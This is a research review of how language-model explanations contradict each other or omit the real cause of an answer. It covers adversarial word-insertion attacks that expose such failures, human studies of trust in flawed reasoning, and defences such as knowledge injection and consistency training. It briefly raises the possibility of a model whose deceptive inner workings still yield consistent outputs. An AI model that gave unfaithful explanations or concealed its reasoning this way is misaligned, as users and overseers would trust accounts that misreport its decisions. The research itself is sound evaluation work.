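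More attempts raise the rate even if the model stays the same. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of exposing a failure, the share of instances with at least one failure after $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each insertion independently has a $p = 2.75\%$ chance of exposing a failure, then $k = 32$ insertions will expose at least one 59% of the time. Atanasova and colleagues tried roughly that many insertions per question, half of them random and half from their trained editor, and found failures on 59.04% of questions. This result is compatible with a failure rate of only a few percent per insertion. The real average must be somewhat higher than 2.75%, because some questions fail much more easily than others. For the same model, random words alone exposed failures on 41.60% of the questions and the editor alone on 46.38%.

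Jiang and colleagues found that extra rounds of token replacement made little difference to MATCHA's success rate on GSM8K. Random tokens already produced wrong reasoning with a right answer 10.0% of the time, and the search added fewer than five percentage points to that rate.

These rates measure how often a search finds a contradiction, not how often users meet one. Suppose that every question has a million possible rewordings, exactly one of which leads to a contradiction. A perfect search would succeed on 100% of the questions, but a user who picked a rewording at random would almost never see a contradiction. To estimate what users see, researchers would need to sample real questions and check the explanations that users receive.

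Arcuschin and colleagues come closest to measuring how often contradictions arise in ordinary use, since they did not search for inputs that cause them. They describe their questions as naturally worded but acknowledge that the questions do not come from real users. They also paired subjects with similar values, which probably produces more errors than everyday comparisons would. A user would have to ask both versions of a question to notice the conflict.

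### What pushes the rates up or down

Exact string matching lowers the success rates of eIA and eKnowIA, which miss contradictions phrased in unexpected words. It can raise the rate of the counterfactual test, which counts a synonym for an inserted word as an omission. Atanasova and colleagues found no synonyms when they checked, so this increase was probably small in their results, but it could be larger for newer models, which write longer explanations.

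Corrections for unnatural inputs lower the success rates, but they rest on small samples. Jang and colleagues report a rate of 12.88%, which would have been about 15.3% without the correction. They based the correction on only 50 hypotheses, so sampling error alone could put the corrected rate anywhere from about 11% to 14%. Atanasova and colleagues made no such correction to their 59.04%. This matters because an unnatural input might mislead people too, as in the balloon problem, where a reader who took "amps-bal" for a name might also have counted 18 balloons.

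Some pairs of outputs counted as contradictions don't contradict each other, which inflates the success rate. Camburu and colleagues' templates can produce such pairs, and *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* describes a similar case as a contradiction. A model was asked why a skier is wearing goggles and answered that they protect her eyes. When "wearing" was changed to "using", it answered "to photograph" because she was using a camera. The second answer is poor, but it doesn't contradict the first, since a skier can wear goggles and use a camera.

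When a language model counts the failures, its errors can raise or lower the measured rate. GPT-4o confirmed 86 of 100 mismatches that Li and colleagues' judge had found. If the same share held for the 67 first wrong answers, the 50.7% rate would fall to about 43%. Arcuschin and colleagues had a stronger model rejudge the responses of three models. It agreed with the original judge on 99.3% of responses, and the failure rates changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. That change is negligible next to GPT-4o-mini's 13.49% rate, but it equals about five of the 4,834 pairs, more than the two pairs that produced the 0.04% rate.

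Judges have particular trouble with missing material. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, removed necessary steps from chains of reasoning and asked language models to find the errors. The judge caught 31% of the omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the possible error types, and it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains with either prompt. When the prompt asked specifically about omissions, the judge caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 50% of the sound chains. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 chains had a missing step, the judge would flag 90 of them along with 450 sound ones.

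### Unfaithful or faulty

Camburu and colleagues argue that a cross-input contradiction reveals an unfaithful explanation, a faulty decision process, or both. When two explanations of the same picture contradict each other, at least one is false. If both explanations are faithful, the model relied on a false claim for at least one answer, so its decision process was faulty. If both decisions were sound, at least one explanation misreports how the model reached its answer.

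In their example, a model answers that a picture shows an animal, because there is a dog, but no Husky, because there is no dog. If the picture does show a dog, several internal processes could produce these two outputs:

| What happened inside the model | Explanations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| It detected the dog for one question and missed it for the other | Both faithful | One faulty |
| It detected a poodle both times | "No dog" is unfaithful | Both sound |
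| It detected the dog both times but says no to any question with a rare word | "No dog" is unfaithful | One faulty |

Given the top row, a contradiction doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, and a developer can't tell from the outputs alone whether to repair the image recognition or the explanations. Camburu and colleagues note that the cause may differ from pair to pair.

The conclusion is stronger when both explanations concern a single decision. Jang and colleagues imagine a passenger who asks a self-driving car why it stopped. The car answers that the light is red, but when the passenger rephrases the question, it answers that the light is green. The car stopped only once, so at least one answer misreports the reason, unless the car acted on both colors. In the dog example, the model processed the picture twice and could have reached a different result each time.

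The argument also depends on reading the explanations literally. A model that detected a poodle might use "no dog" as loose shorthand for "no dog of that kind". The explanation would then be poorly worded, but a reader might not call it unfaithful.

### Why passing a test does not establish faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The dog example suggests that consistency across inputs isn't necessary, because both explanations can be faithful and still conflict. Their claim that consistency is necessary is more convincing for a single input, where reasoning that ends in "C" can't fully account for the answer "D".

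Consistency isn't sufficient to show that an explanation reflects how a model reached its decision. For example, a model could judge which of two cities is larger by how often their names occur in its training data, then make up areas to match. It would give the same answer and the same figures whichever city came first, so it would pass the reversed-question test even though the areas played no part in its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore say they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to reflect the model's internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank raise the more worrying possibility that a model with deceptive inner workings could keep its outputs consistent.

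A pass also applies only to the test used. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same models and data, the results differed widely. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the ranking of models also changed with the type of attack. When MATCHA inserted tokens, its average success rate was lowest against Qwen 2.5-7B, at 3.7%, compared with 11.9% against Mistral-7B. When it altered the numbers that represent the question inside the model, the rate rose to 8.8% against Qwen and fell to 7.1% against Mistral.

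### Edits too weak to matter

Some tests plant a mistake in the model's written reasoning instead of editing the question, and count an unchanged answer as a failure. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) argues that many such mistakes give the model no reason to change its answer. In one altered chain of reasoning, "Snow is cold, and it can be slippery" became "Snow is warm, and it can be very sticky", but the next step still stated that sandals in snow leave your feet cold and wet.

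Le and colleagues rate the strength of an edit from 0 to 3:

- **0:** the meaning stays the same, or the change doesn't affect the reasoning.
- **1:** the meaning shifts slightly, but the original answer keeps its support.
- **2:** the original answer loses support, without a clear shift to another option.
- **3:** the support clearly shifts to another option.

The language model Gemini 3 Flash assigned the ratings. On 96 edited questions and 96 edited chains, its ratings correlated closely with a human annotator's, at about 0.89 for each type. A standard measure of how much two texts differ in meaning had almost no correlation with the human ratings. It can't detect, for instance, that changing bacon from a meat to a vegetable may be irrelevant to the question.

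They then rated edits from an earlier study by Tutek and colleagues, which covered four small language models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. In every set, more than half the edits had a strength of 0 or 1. For most of the models, fewer than 10% had a strength of 3. Tutek and colleagues had nevertheless expected the answers to change, so their test could make a model look inconsistent when nothing had disturbed its reasoning.

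To separate the two cases, Le and colleagues calculate a flip rate $\text{FR}(s)$ for each strength $s$, the share of edits of that strength that change the answer. A consistent model should have a high $\text{FR}(3)$ and a low $\text{FR}(0)$. The difference between them, in percentage points, serves as an overall score. These are the scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions:

| Model | Edited reasoning | Edited question |
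|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7 | 53.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.2 | 51.9 |
| Phi-3 mini | 34.5 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 68.5 |

Llama 3 8B ranks last for edits to the reasoning and first for edits to the question. Le and colleagues conclude that models can be compared fairly only within one type of edit.

Strong edits to the question changed 84% of Llama 3 8B's answers on this dataset, and strong edits to the reasoning changed 29%. Some of that gap is expected, because an edited question may really have a different answer, while a mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the correct answer. A model that has learned that snow is cold can reasonably ignore a sentence saying it is warm, so an unchanged answer could reflect that learning rather than inconsistency. The 29% is also based on relatively few edits, and the judge sometimes rates an edit of strength 2 as a 3.

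The results for the weakest edits also matter for the counterfactual test. Strength-0 edits to the question, such as paraphrases, often changed more than 20% of the answers. When an edit that keeps the meaning flips an answer, the model is unstable, but its explanation may not be leaving out a hidden reason. Le and colleagues did not check what the explanations mentioned, so it is unclear how many omitted causes reflect only this instability.

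### Do people notice bad explanations?

Park and colleagues tested whether people can find errors in a model's reasoning. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture, and had a language model write a sound chain of reasoning for each. They left some chains intact and altered the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or making up a detail. Each of 800 online workers read one chain and its verdict, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

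| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Made-up detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Some reported errors were probably guesses, since 15.5% of participants reported one in sound reasoning. If the same share would have reported an error whatever they read, only about 28% noticed the missing steps and 63% noticed the contradictions. These figures may still overstate how often people notice errors in ordinary use, because the study asked participants directly whether there was an error.

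Participants who missed an error in flawed reasoning gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for unaltered reasoning, while those who reported an error gave an average of 1.99. Participants reported errors in 40.5% of the reasoning chains with confident phrases such as "without doubt" and in 50.4% of those with hedges such as "perhaps", but their trust ratings hardly differed between the two.

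The contradictions in this study are closest to explanation-answer mismatches, because the conflict was visible in a single output. Nearly a third of participants did not report even these. An omitted cause should be harder to notice than a missing step, since the explanation can be complete and logical without mentioning the word that changed the answer. Readers cannot notice a cross-input contradiction if they see only one of the explanations, and each participant saw only one.

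An explanation can also be free of contradictions and still support a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, gave 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation for each question. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in various styles, and the researchers removed the least convincing ones. For each question, participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

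Participants said they relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust in those cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

The figures 4.53 and 4.59 are close partly because of how Fan and colleagues divided the cases. People who recognized a wrong answer would tend to cite their own knowledge, which leaves those who didn't recognize it in the explanation group. The comparison also can't show that the explanations created the trust, because every answer came with an explanation.

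Fan and colleagues report that explanations with citations or statistics and a neutral tone were especially persuasive. The ranking of individual styles is less certain. They tested 126 combinations, with an average of about 49 ratings of wrong answers each, so some would score well above the rest by chance. Difficulty had a clearer effect. Trust in wrong answers averaged 4.73 on hard questions and about a point lower on easy ones, where participants were more likely to know the answer themselves.

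## What reduces these contradictions?

Researchers have tried adding background facts to the input, training models on consistent explanations, and having models revise what they wrote. Most of these defences help somewhat, but none of the studies tested its defence against an attacker who knew about it and chose edits to get around it. Such an attacker would probably do better, so the reported gains may overstate the protection.

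### Adding facts from a knowledge base

Jang and colleagues, who developed eKnowIA, also proposed a defence against cross-input contradictions. They call it KNOW. It adds common-sense facts from ConceptNet to the input in four steps:

1. Find the entities in the part of the input that the attack keeps fixed, such as the premise.
2. Collect every ConceptNet entry that contains one of them, such as "dirt bike is a motorcycle".
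3. Score the entries.
4. For each entity, turn the highest-scoring entry into text and add it to the input after the word "Context:".

The score of entry $j$ is

$$s_j = w_j \times \frac{N}{N_{r_j}}, \qquad N = \sum_{j=1}^{K} N_{r_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight ConceptNet gives the entry, $N_{r_j}$ is the number of collected entries with the same relation, and $K$ is the number of entries that contain the entity. Since $N$ is the same for all entries about an entity, the ranking depends only on $w_j / N_{r_j}$, which favors rarer relations. Suppose eight entries use the vague relation "related to" and two use "is a". A "related to" entry with a weight of 2 gets $2/8 = 0.25$, and an "is a" entry with a weight of 1 gets $1/2 = 0.5$, so the second one wins.

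For the dirt bike premise, KNOW added that a dirt bike is a motorcycle and that air has oxygen, along with an entry linking "desert" to "leave". WT5-base then predicted entailment for both hypotheses and explained both times that a dirt bike is a motorbike.

The added facts sometimes removed a contradiction even when they did not directly address it. For a premise about a dog near snow, looking at water, NILE without the defence generated an explanation that a dog is not a bird for one hypothesis and that a dog is a bird for another. When KNOW added that dogs are distinct from cats, the contradiction disappeared. Jang and colleagues think the model inferred that dogs differ from other animals too. But any added text might have changed the output enough to make this particular attack fail, and they report no comparison with unrelated facts.

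In another case, the premise describes a family with ocean waves lapping at their feet, and KNOW added the fact that feet have fingerprints. WT5-base still generated one explanation saying that the waves imply the family is at the beach and another, for a new hypothesis, saying that the waves imply they are not.

The attack had these results with and without the defence:

| Dataset | Model | Success rate | With KNOW | Hit rate | With KNOW |
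|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | NILE | 3.13% | 2.42% | 2.27% | 1.99% |
| e-SNLI | WT5-base | 12.88% | 11.45% | 1.70% | 1.19% |
| CoS-E | CAGE | 0.42% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| CoS-E | WT5-base | 0.95% | 0.84% | 0.12% | 0.09% |

Accuracy and human ratings of the explanations stayed the same or rose slightly.

Jang and colleagues report that KNOW protected 58% of the examples on which the attack had succeeded, and that on average 20% of the remaining contradictions were new. These figures suggest that the number of vulnerable examples fell by almost half. Of 100 originally vulnerable examples, 42 would remain vulnerable, and new ones would bring the total to about 53.

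For WT5-base on e-SNLI, however, the attack's success rate fell by only a ninth. If KNOW had protected 58% of the vulnerable examples there, more than half of the remaining contradictions would have to be new. If only 20% of the remaining contradictions were new, KNOW protected about 29% of the vulnerable examples. The overall figures may give every model equal weight, including CAGE, whose vulnerable questions fell from four to one.

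Jang and colleagues reran eKnowIA on the defended models, so it could find new hypotheses, but they didn't adapt it to the defence. They checked whether KNOW had supplied the same facts that the attack uses, and found that only 0.3% of the entries overlapped on e-SNLI and none on CoS-E. An attacker aware of KNOW could look for explanations that the added facts don't cover, like the one about the beach.

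### Explaining the words in a question

*Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE* describes a similar defence for questions about images. GPT-4o writes a short background statement about the question's main concepts, and the model receives this statement with the question. The researchers retrained the model on this longer input until it regained its original accuracy. They designed the defence for attacks that replace a word in the question and did not test it against object removal.

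For the question "Is this room neat?", GPT-4o stated that cleanliness depends on the absence of dirt, dust or clutter, and the model's explanation changed from "There is a toilet and a sink" to "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor." The researchers report that the defence made explanations more similar to human ones, even among explanations given with correct answers. They did not measure how many contradictions it removed.

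The statements can also be irrelevant. For a question about whether a dress has sleeves, one statement usefully described different kinds of sleeves, but another said only that "the dress" might refer to the dress that became famous in 2015 because people disagreed about its colors.

A more serious problem is that GPT-4o seems to have written the statements from the original questions. The researchers say a statement drawn from the unedited question about a dress helps when the attack changes "dress" to "gown". Similarly, when the attack changed "event" to "invitational", the statement defined events. In real use, the system would receive only the edited question. The defence also made the model answer yes to the question about an invitational, and that answer may be wrong.

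### Training on consistent explanations

Explanation-consistency finetuning, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, targets a slightly different contradiction, in which a model's explanation for its answer to one question conflicts with its answer to another. For example, a model might explain that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, but then answer that penguins can't.

To build the training data, the researchers gave GPT-4 a question and an explanation and used it to generate related questions whose answers should follow from the explanation. They then had Claude 2 answer those questions, with the original explanation in its prompt and an instruction to stay consistent with it. They trained LLaMA-2 on the results.

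In their own illustration, the consistent answer is "all birds can fly so penguins can fly". A model can therefore learn to extend a false claim instead of correcting it.

Another language model, playing the part of a user, reads an explanation and predicts how the explaining model will answer follow-up questions. The consistency score is the share of actual answers that match these predictions.

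| Follow-up questions | Datasets | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | Four used in training | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Related | Seven others | 76.1% | 79.4% |
| Rephrased | Seven others | 73.7% | 77.1% |

These are relative gains of 10.0% on the training datasets and about 4.5% on the others. Even after training, more than a fifth of the answers on the other datasets contradicted what the explanation led the simulated user to expect. About half of the gain on rephrased questions came from one medical dataset, PubMedQA, and the score on another dataset, BoolQ, fell slightly.

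The training doesn't always change the explanation. When asked whether one superhero film came out after another, LLaMA-2 gave almost the same release dates before and after training, but its consistency score rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because its follow-up answers changed. Consistency improved by about 6% on questions the model answered correctly and about 1% on those it got wrong.

Average accuracy rose by two to three percentage points. But when LLaMA-2 generated its own training data for one dataset, consistency rose by 4.4% and accuracy fell by 5.4%.

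Chen and colleagues did not test the trained model against any attacker. GPT-4 wrote the follow-up questions for both training and testing, so the test resembled the training.

### Revising the explanation

In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tried to reduce omitted causes by having models revise their explanations up to three times without changing their answers. Before each revision, the model either critiqued its own explanation or, in other versions, received a list of the five input words that mattered most to its answer. The researchers chose these words by asking the model, by using its attention weights, or by using integrated gradients, a mathematical estimate of each word's influence on the output.

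They used the counterfactual test on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o inserted an adjective or adverb into each input in 20 different ways. The table shows how often the explanation left out the inserted word when the answer flipped, averaged over the four models:

| Explanation | ComVE | ECQA | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70.7% | 47.8% | 46.0% | 54.8% |
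| Most typical of 20 versions | 66.9% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 49.7% |
| Revised after a written critique | 61.9% | 43.3% | 37.6% | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model chose | 51.2% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Revised with words chosen by attention | 50.5% | 29.9% | 27.7% | 36.0% |
| Revised with words chosen by integrated gradients | 50.6% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 36.3% |

The best method reduced the rate from 54.81% to 36.02%. The inserted words flipped the answers just as often, but the explanations were more likely to mention them.

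The test favors this method because an explanation passes if it contains the inserted word, and the feedback lists words for the model to include. An e-SNLI pair has only about twenty words, so even five random ones would often include the inserted word. The explanations also grew longer with each revision. Wang and Atanasova used only the original test. A measure such as the phi-CCT, which lowers the score when explanations also mention insertions that don't change the prediction, would show whether the revised explanations are more informative or just cover more of the input.

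They conclude that models can identify the words behind their answers, since asking the model for them worked almost as well as the other two methods. But the three methods might also work similarly well because any list of prominent words makes an explanation mention more of the input.

GPT-4o chose the insertions without regard to the defence. An attacker who knew about the defence could look for words that flip the answer but don't appear in the list of five.

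### Training models to identify the words that matter

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, also addressed explanations that miss the real cause, but through training. They estimated the influence of each word $w$ in an input $x$ by hiding it:

$$I(w \mid x) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w}),$$

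where $\hat{y}$ is the model's prediction and $x_{-w}$ is the input with the word blacked out. The most influential word is the one whose removal lowers the probability of the prediction most.

The researchers then trained two versions of the language model Tulu-2 to name the word that most influenced a prediction, black it out, or replace it with one that would change the prediction. For example, if the model predicts that "I hate waking up early" is negative and "hate" is the most influential word, "love" would be a good replacement.

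Doi and colleagues call the replacements counterfactual explanations. As in the tests by Kalyvas and colleagues, the model makes the edit itself and passes if its own prediction then flips. These are the pass rates before and after training on replacements:

| Task | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 17.3% | 24.1% | 30.3% | 59.5% |
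| SNLI | 7.6% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |
| Topics of news stories | 8.7% | 24.9% | 4.9% | 41.7% |

Five of the six scores rose, some of them greatly, but the larger model's score on SNLI fell. Its accuracy on that task also fell, from 81.4% to 69.8%. Doi and colleagues consider the models' accuracy after training good enough for the test. The scores leave out explanations that broke the format rules, so the before and after figures may cover different examples.

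Training on one type of explanation often improved the others. A model trained only to name influential words also became better at replacing them, which suggests that it learned more than a format. But each training explanation concerned a single word, so the results don't show whether free-text explanations would improve. The study also did not include an attacker.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) applies a related idea to whole explanations. The model writes five explanations for each decision, and the researchers estimate how strongly each input word influenced the decision and each explanation. They then train the model to prefer the explanation whose ranking of influential words best matches the decision's over the one whose ranking matches worst. This makes the explanation and the decision depend on more similar words, but the explanation can still fail to mention a word that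 influenced both.

### Making the answer match the reasoning

The same kind of preference training can target mismatches between explanations and answers. *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) measured how strongly an explanation supports or opposes the model's prediction. By this measure, more than 62% of explanations from language models were not consistent with the prediction, and preference training improved consistency. The 62% can include explanations that offer little support for the model's answer without supporting another one, so it is not a rate of outright mismatches.

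Li and colleagues tried a direct repair for the mismatches that appeared when users pushed back on correct answers. If the judge found that the model's reasoning had reached a different option from its answer, the model rewrote the answer to match the reasoning. The repair did more harm than good on both sets of multiple-choice questions:

| Questions | Answers corrected | Answers made wrong | Change in accuracy |
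|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | 13% | 56% | −2.6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 19% | 35% | −1.7 points |

The middle columns give shares of the replies that triggered the repair. Accuracy hardly changed on the GSM8K math problems, where mismatches were rare.

Li and colleagues attribute the harm to reasoning that mentions both the user's wrong option and the right one, because the model may adopt the wrong one when it rewrites its answer.

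There may also be a simpler reason. The repair can only do harm where the answer would otherwise have been right. In some of these cases the reasoning may have been wrong, and even a perfect repair would then replace the right answer with a wrong one. The repair has no access to the correct answer, so it can't identify whether the answer or the reasoning is right. GPT-4o's check of the judge doesn't rule this out, because its sample contained no right answers with wrong reasoning.

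The objections were the same as in the main experiment, so they were not designed to defeat the repair. Li and colleagues suggest intervening as the model generates each word of its answer, but they have not found a method that works.

### Labels that are harder to flip

Writing an explanation first can also make a model's label harder to flip, which is a separate benefit from making its explanations consistent. In *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) built explain-then-predict models for e-SNLI and attacked them with programs that replace words with near-synonyms. When one of these programs, TextFooler, edited the hypothesis, it flipped the label 88.46% of the time for a model without explanations and 81.46% for the best model with them. When it edited the premise, the rates were 72.16% and 67.33%.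 The model with explanations was slightly less accurate on unedited inputs (87.97% versus 90.13%).

In these models, a second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. About four out of five attempts to attack the best model by editing the hypothesis changed the label, which means the model wrote an explanation that the second network took to support a different label. Koulakos and colleagues did not check how many of these explanations contradicted the original ones. The explanation could also have changed when the label stayed the same.

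In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) had language models write an explanation for every possible label before choosing one. They tested five models on eight datasets designed to be harder than the examples in the prompt. For each model, this method was more accurate on at least six of the datasets than giving one explanation or none. On one difficult NLI dataset, GPT-4o got 67.6% right when it explained every label, 63.9% with a single explanation and 61.1% with none. On ordinary questions about whether two sentences mean the same thing, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.7% with no explanations to 78.9% when it explained both labels.

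This method makes the model write explanations for labels that it does not choose as its final answer. For a single pair of sentences, it may write one explanation for entailment and another for contradiction, and at least one of them must be wrong. The final label may be more reliable, but a reader still has to work out which explanation, if any, the model relied on.
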